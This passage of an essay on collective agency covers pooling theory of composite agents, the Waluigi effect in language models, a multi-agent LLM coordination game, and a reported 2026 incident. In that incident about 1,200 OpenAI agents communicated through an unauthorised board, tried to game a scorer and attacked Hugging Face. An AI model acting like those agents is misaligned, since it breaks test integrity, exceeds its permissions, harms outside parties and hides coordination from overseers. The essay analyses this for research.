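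| Linear pool | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.0041 |

Each member loses 0.0041 when the logarithmic pool evens out the probabilities of A and B. Each also gains 0.0053 because the pool gives C a slightly higher probability than either member does, so both gain overall.

The members can't all gain when there are only two outcomes, because the pooled probability lies between their own. If one member gives "yes" 60% and the other gives it 90%, the logarithmic pool gives it 79%, so the first member gains 0.075 and the second loses 0.250. If the two members favour different outcomes, both lose. Lee and colleagues state the result for two members, but it extends to larger groups, since a member at one end of the range always loses.

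They prove that with three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which everyone gains, though some sets of members can't all gain under any weights. Under linear pooling, the members can never all gain, however many outcomes there are, because the average of several different distributions is more spread out than they typically are, which lowers the log scores. Linear pooling is equivalent to drawing a member at random and letting it decide, so if members vote directly on outcomes, the random ballot in Ngo's earlier proposal fails the test in the paper he co-wrote.

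The gains mean less than they seem to, because a member's expected log score is highest when its favourite outcome is certain. Member 1 would gain 0.287 if C were certain, about 230 times what it gains from the pool. It benefits from joining only because, in the theory, it can't make C more likely by itself. The theory also can't distinguish expecting an outcome from wanting it, so a doctor who gives a patient a 90% chance of dying would count as favouring the death.

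The theory is more useful for relating levels. If we replace a member with several smaller ones that pool to form it, and divide its weight among them to match, the group's distribution stays the same. But the smaller members may not all gain from the group, even if the original member does. For example, we can split member 1 into two equally weighted parts with distributions (0.113, 0.038, 0.849) and (0.031, 0.041, 0.928). Member 1 still gains from the group, but its first part gains 0.094 while its second loses 0.086. So the theory can express a conflict between levels, as Kulveit requires. It doesn't yet cover members that lie, bargain or try to change each other.

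An agent's behaviour also doesn't reveal what its parts are, or whether it has any. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be split into any number of different parts. For example, a fair coin is the equal pool of one member that gives heads a 90% probability and another that gives tails 90%, but the pool would be the same if both figures were 99%.

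### Claims about language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and training raises the log probability of the text it learns from. Lee and colleagues therefore treat this log probability, called the log score, as the utility that training maximises. Many networks also convert a list of scores into probabilities in their last step, so writing those scores as a sum amounts to splitting the model into a logarithmic pool.

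One application of the theorem is to the *Waluigi effect*, named after Luigi's rival in Nintendo's games. Users have reported that training a model to play a helpful character ("Luigi") can make the opposite character ("Waluigi") easier to bring out. Under the theorem, an opposed component must gain weight if Luigi's weight rises enough while the model's overall behaviour changes little and no component that agrees with Luigi loses weight.

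The conclusion depends heavily on how much training allows the model's behaviour to change. Suppose the extra weight on Luigi would move the behaviour by 5 units, but training allows a move of only 2. Other changes in weight must then offset at least 3 units. If reducing the weight on the friendly components can't offset that much, the weight on an opposed component has to increase. If training allowed a move of 5 units, no offset would be needed.

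A second theorem shows that, for the same small change to the model, bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing him reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than only reinforcing Luigi does. This is a first-order result, so it ignores higher-order effects, which matter more as the change gets larger.

Neither theorem is strong evidence about real models. As evidence of the effect, the paper cites a forum post, a wiki page and a newsletter. It supports its own claims with proofs, not experiments. Lee and colleagues call the analysis a theoretical baseline and say that the components need not match any persona or circuit in a trained model. The theory also treats one step of text at a time, whereas a character becomes apparent over a whole conversation. To test the theory, we would need to find the components in a model by an independent method and measure their weights before and after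 training.

### Do the same rules hold at every scale?

Ngo expects a scale-free theory, one that applies at every level, because he sees similar patterns in companies, countries and people's inner conflicts. One reader replied that evolution treats the levels differently. An animal's organs survive or die together, so selection favours organs that cooperate. Animals in a group have partly separate fates, so they also compete. Training may also treat one level differently from the others when an AI system learns as a unit.

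The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small animals, each specialised for a job such as floating, stinging or digesting. One critic of Ngo argues that the members of such a tight coalition become parts of a machine, so ordinary single-agent theory describes the whole better than a theory of coalitions. The critic adds that some levels contain no agents. A kidney acts less like an agent than a cell does, and a computer's transistors don't act like agents at all. Even Ngo's hierarchy ends at simple parts, such as one that only has to pick up a cup within the next second.

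Coordination also takes more effort as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs and can settle most things by talking, but 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs and need managers and written rules.

A theory can allow for all this if it uses the same kind of object at every level and lets quantities such as shared fate and the cost of communication vary. Newton's laws apply to both a dust grain and a planet, though air resistance matters only to the grain. These objections are more serious for the stronger idea that the same mixture of cooperation and competition recurs at every level. But a reader of Kulveit's post, drawing on physics, warned that the rules themselves may change between small and large scales. The theory of heat, for example, uses quantities such as temperature that don't apply to a single molecule.

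### Should single agents come first?

The reader who proposed the matching-pennies model described earlier thinks a full theory of groups first requires a better theory of single agents, though starting with groups may also help. Another reader argued that composite agents need no theory of their own, because one agent can choose to listen to others and do what their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to leaving companies out of economics because individuals could sign separate contracts with each other. Describing a company as a set of separate contracts might capture the same facts, but it would make a dispute over company policy hard to see.

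Researchers had to change AIXI's foundations before it could reason about agents as powerful as itself, and they might have to change them again for groups. This is a reason not to finish the single-agent theory before extending it.

A more basic objection is that minds may not be groups of agents at all. A reader of Kulveit's post said that this idea, familiar since Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), describes the human mind very poorly and appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. Kulveit disagrees, and expects the first AI systems with general human-level abilities to be as composite as human minds. Ngo's critic points to simple chess programs, which search through possible moves and score the positions with a fixed formula. They pursue a goal without containing any smaller agents.

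Ngo answers that a strong chess program can calculate so far ahead that it doesn't need another part to check its plans. An agent planning in the real world can't calculate that far ahead, so it needs a part that can object to a clever plan because similar plans have failed, even if that part can't find the mistake. This is a good argument for keeping several models of the world, but a model can provide a useful check without having goals of its own, as a smoke alarm does. To show that a mind's parts are agents, we would have to run the test of changed consequences on the parts themselves, and neither side reports doing so.

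### Different agents for different questions

The essay *a phylogeny of agents* argues that one notion of agency may not be enough even at a single level. An economist may see an ant colony as a market in which strong pheromone trails work like high prices and attract more workers. A biologist may see it as one organism that keeps itself alive, and a cognitive scientist may see it as a system that stores memories in its trails. The essay builds on Abel and colleagues' argument that agency depends on the observer's frame, and suggests that each field developed its notion to solve its own prediction problems. It proposes tracing how these notions are related, much as biologists trace the descent of species.

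The choice of notion of agency can affect what people consider safe. The essay gives the example of a company run entirely by AI systems. An economist might find that it obeys the law and responds properly to prices, while someone who studies cooperation might find that it is driving its rivals into a dangerous race. Someone who thinks of it as an organism might worry that it has no reserves for a crisis. All three could be right. However, the essay is a research proposal. It says that each field's models predict ant behaviour well, but it doesn't compare their predictions.

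This pluralism is compatible with Kulveit's requirement about types. An economist could use one model for both a shopper and a shop, a biologist could use another for both a cell and an animal, and each theory would be scale-free. Some descriptions can still be better than others. For example, a model of the colony as a market might predict that the ants will leave a shrinking food source gradually, while a model of it as an organism might predict that they will stay until the food is gone. We could then watch the ants to find out which model is wrong.

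## Have groups of AI agents become collective agents?

Developers usually test AI systems one at a time, but they increasingly run many together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists *emergent agency* among the risks this creates. Systems that are harmless separately may form a group with new capabilities or goals.

Agents that complement each other can gain new capabilities as a group. Suppose one assistant can read a company's customer records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can send email but can't see the records. If they share a folder, together they can leak records that neither could leak alone. A group can also gain a new goal, as when the two thermostats set to 20 and 22°C held a room near 21°C, which testing either thermostat alone would never reveal.

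We can find out what a group can do by giving it hard tasks, but to find out whether it has a goal, we have to change the consequences of its actions and see whether it adapts.

### A guessing game for language models

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for joint structure in groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents then learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't talk, see each other's guesses or learn the group's size.

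Agents that all think alike do badly at this game. Suppose ten agents have a target of 237. If they all guess 23, the total is 230, and if they all guess 24, it is 240, so they can alternate between the two forever. They win if seven of them guess 24 and three guess 23. In preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for ten agents were a little over half the odds for three.

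Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. In the third, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

### Telling joint structure from similarity

Agents' behavior can be correlated because they are coordinating or because they are alike. To distinguish these causes, Riedl measured *synergy*, the information that several variables provide together but none provides alone.

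Suppose we want to predict whether a group's next total will be too high or too low, and the two are equally likely. If two agents always guess alike and their shared guess determines the result, we get the full bit of information from either agent's guess, and the other's adds nothing. This is *redundancy*. Now suppose the next total is too high exactly when one agent has just guessed high and the other low. We can then predict the result with certainty from both guesses, but no better than chance from either one alone.

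One of Riedl's scores compares the whole group with its parts:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* is mutual information. If the error stays the same from one round to the next, the score in the first example is 1 − 2 = −1, and ten identical agents would score −9. In the second example, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. A positive score is therefore a sign of synergy, but a negative score doesn't rule synergy out, because redundancy can outweigh it.

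Short games can also produce positive scores by luck, so Riedl compared the real games with shuffled versions. One shuffle randomly reassigns guesses among the agents, which destroys any stable roles. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, so the agent keeps its own habits but its guesses no longer line up with those of the others.

### More organised, but no more successful

Pooled over all the games, the synergy scores were clearly higher than chance in every condition. But only about 3.5% of individual games passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, and about 5% would pass it if there were no synergy at all. The results are therefore evidence of synergy across the games as a whole, but little evidence about any one group. After corrections for bias, synergy was strongest in the plain groups and weakest in those told to think about the others (*p* = 0.02), so synergy by itself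 is not a sign of good teamwork.

A second measure separated the conditions better. Riedl calculated how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted almost nothing in the first two conditions, but they clearly predicted the error when agents were instructed to think about the others. Agents with personas also differed more consistently from one another, and the instruction increased these differences. However, the guesses of three agents predicted the error no better than those of the best two. Riedl concludes that the agents were mostly aligning with the feedback they all received, not forming more complex combinations.

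*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) repeats Riedl's suggestion that the instruction moves a group from a chaotic state to a stable one. But success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Across all the games, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. This fits the example with the target of 237, where the agents have to make different guesses while pursuing the same total.

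Groups of a small Llama model mostly alternated between too high and too low. Agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes reasoned endlessly about the group.

These groups pursued a target, but Riedl gave every member that goal and didn't test how the group would respond if it changed. He describes synergy as a structural property that much simpler systems can also have. The experiment shows that a prompt can change how a group is organised, at least in this one game.

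### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, a much larger group formed without anyone intending it. OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks, running tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and each was supposed to work alone. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

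Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents wanted a general way to get a passing score anyway, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

The first message on the main board was a request for help. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The board's founder sent it a file of notes, and it became a major coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of the board's total while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with this coordinator. Other coordinators in the attack assigned agents to separate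 lines of work, and this one did not lead the attack.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. A project could have an owner, and other agents could call for a HOLD or a VETO. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and restored the file when no veto came. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead.

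New conventions spread when old ones caused problems. The board became so crowded that agents set up personal mailboxes, and METR counted about 19,500 messages that used them. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys for checking signatures, but at least one agent apparently trusted a signature without checking it.

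Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that hesitated wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective", and tried to delay. It then apparently decided to keep its promise after another agent reminded it.

The records were far too long for people to read, so METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, do much of the analysis behind this account. METR warns that these agents may have exaggerated how well the group was coordinated.

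### An order without a founder

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that a social order with no single author emerged on the board. The agents created conventions and commitments through thousands of small exchanges, and later agents treated these as reasons to act. For example, an agent might wait because another had called a HOLD. Grinbaum calls this loop *self-transcendence* because rules that the agents made together came to constrain them as if from outside.

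The title refers to a story in the ancient Book of Enoch, in which 200 angels bind themselves into a group by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. Nobody has found such an oath in the board's records. Grinbaum expects people to invent a founding moment anyway, perhaps by treating the first request for help as the birth of the collective, because a long series of small steps is hard to turn into a story. A visible coordinator can also look like the leader of the whole group.

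He claims less agency for the collective than press terms like "swarm" and "hive mind" suggest. He describes it as more than a statistical aggregate but less than a corporate agent, since its membership kept changing and it had no unified decision procedure. He compares its independence from its members to that of a queue or a market. A queue constrains the people standing in it, but we can predict what it will do without attributing a goal to it.

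### Or many copies doing the same thing?

A simpler explanation is that near-identical models with similar tasks act alike. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran the same research model, so they were functionally similar in many of the ways that copies are. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. They may have decided collectively, or each may have responded to the same opportunity in the same way. Similarity also seems to explain the mailboxes, which two agents apparently invented independently within about five hours.

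The model's training may explain much of the teamwork as well. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to each other, and believes the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from this training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and the agents that created the July board had trained while an earlier board existed. Some of the continuity between the boards may therefore come from the model rather than the group.

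These agents could have divided up the work even if they were identical, because identical agents can take different roles when their situations differ. For instance, an agent with a large budget may start coordinating, while one whose budget is about to run out volunteers for an experiment. The cells of an animal's body also share their genes and specialise according to where they are. So similarity can explain how the group became organised without settling whether it was an agent. If anything, similarity makes a collective agent easier to form, because copies have fewer differences to overcome.

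### How the group measures up

The record is clear evidence that the agents shared state. Agents wrote to the board, others read it, and what they read changed what they did. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of agents to over 90% after one agent confirmed a discovery that others could use. But traders who respond to a common price also share state, and no one needs to regard them as one agent.

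It is less clear that there was a stable collective goal. For several days, the largest projects had the same purpose, to get the scorer to accept work it should have failed. But each agent with an impossible task already had its own reason to want this, and several agents with a common goal are not necessarily one agent. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and detected an interest in the scorer in 97, in finding solutions or other agents' records in 89, and in helping the others in only 21. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't check these classifications in detail.

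The risky experiments are better evidence of a goal beyond the members' own, but many volunteers already believed that they couldn't pass. One reasoned that it had little to lose because its own utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one series of experiments cancelled its own experiment just before submitting its work, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. The agents' written reasoning may also not reflect what caused their behaviour.

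We have only suggestive evidence that groups of agents respond to changed incentives. One agent tried a dangerous experiment on its own workspace and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat it, and the agents became more cautious. They had learned something about the action's consequences, but nobody had changed those consequences to see whether the group would adapt. The rush to join the attack is also only suggestive, since each agent may have responded to the new opportunity for its own reasons.

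The evidence on consistency over time is mixed. Projects passed from one agent to another, and conventions outlasted the agents that introduced them. But agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and OpenAI concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators, and activity then fell sharply. Because so many ordinary members stopped at the same time, we can't tell how far the group depended on its coordinators.

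The group's beliefs also followed the evidence only sometimes. When agents blamed memory errors for unexplained restarts, others reported counterexamples and the idea lost support. But the agents also spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer never made. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed the scorer would also examine how they got them. This error doesn't disqualify the group, because List and Pettit's conditions allow an agent to make mistakes. It does show that 1,200 agents who share their conclusions can also share a false assumption, especially if most are copies of one model.

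### What would decide the open questions

We could use the existing records to see how much of the apparent coordination came from similar habits, by shifting each agent's history in time as Riedl did with the guesses. We could also compare the agents that used the board with agents that had the same tasks but never found it, though METR's transcripts cover only the first group.

The other questions require new experiments in a securely isolated copy of the setting:

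| Question | Experiment | Result that would favour a collective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the group have a goal of its own? | Ask agents with a good chance of passing to give it up for the others | They agree when the group would gain more than they lose, and refuse otherwise |
| Does it respond to changed incentives? | Change what the scorer rewards and tell only a few members | The whole group reorganises, and a single-agent model predicts how |
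| Does it stay consistent when members leave? | Stop the coordinators but leave everyone else running | Other agents take over and keep to earlier decisions |

Even these results would need to be compared with a model of many separate agents, as in the causal tests described earlier. For example, if each agent cares about the others' success, it might give up its own chance even though the group has no goal beyond those of its members.

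Outsiders can't run these experiments on the original model. METR could not query it, and OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. That data could show how much of the delegation and self-sacrifice the model had learned before any agent found the board.
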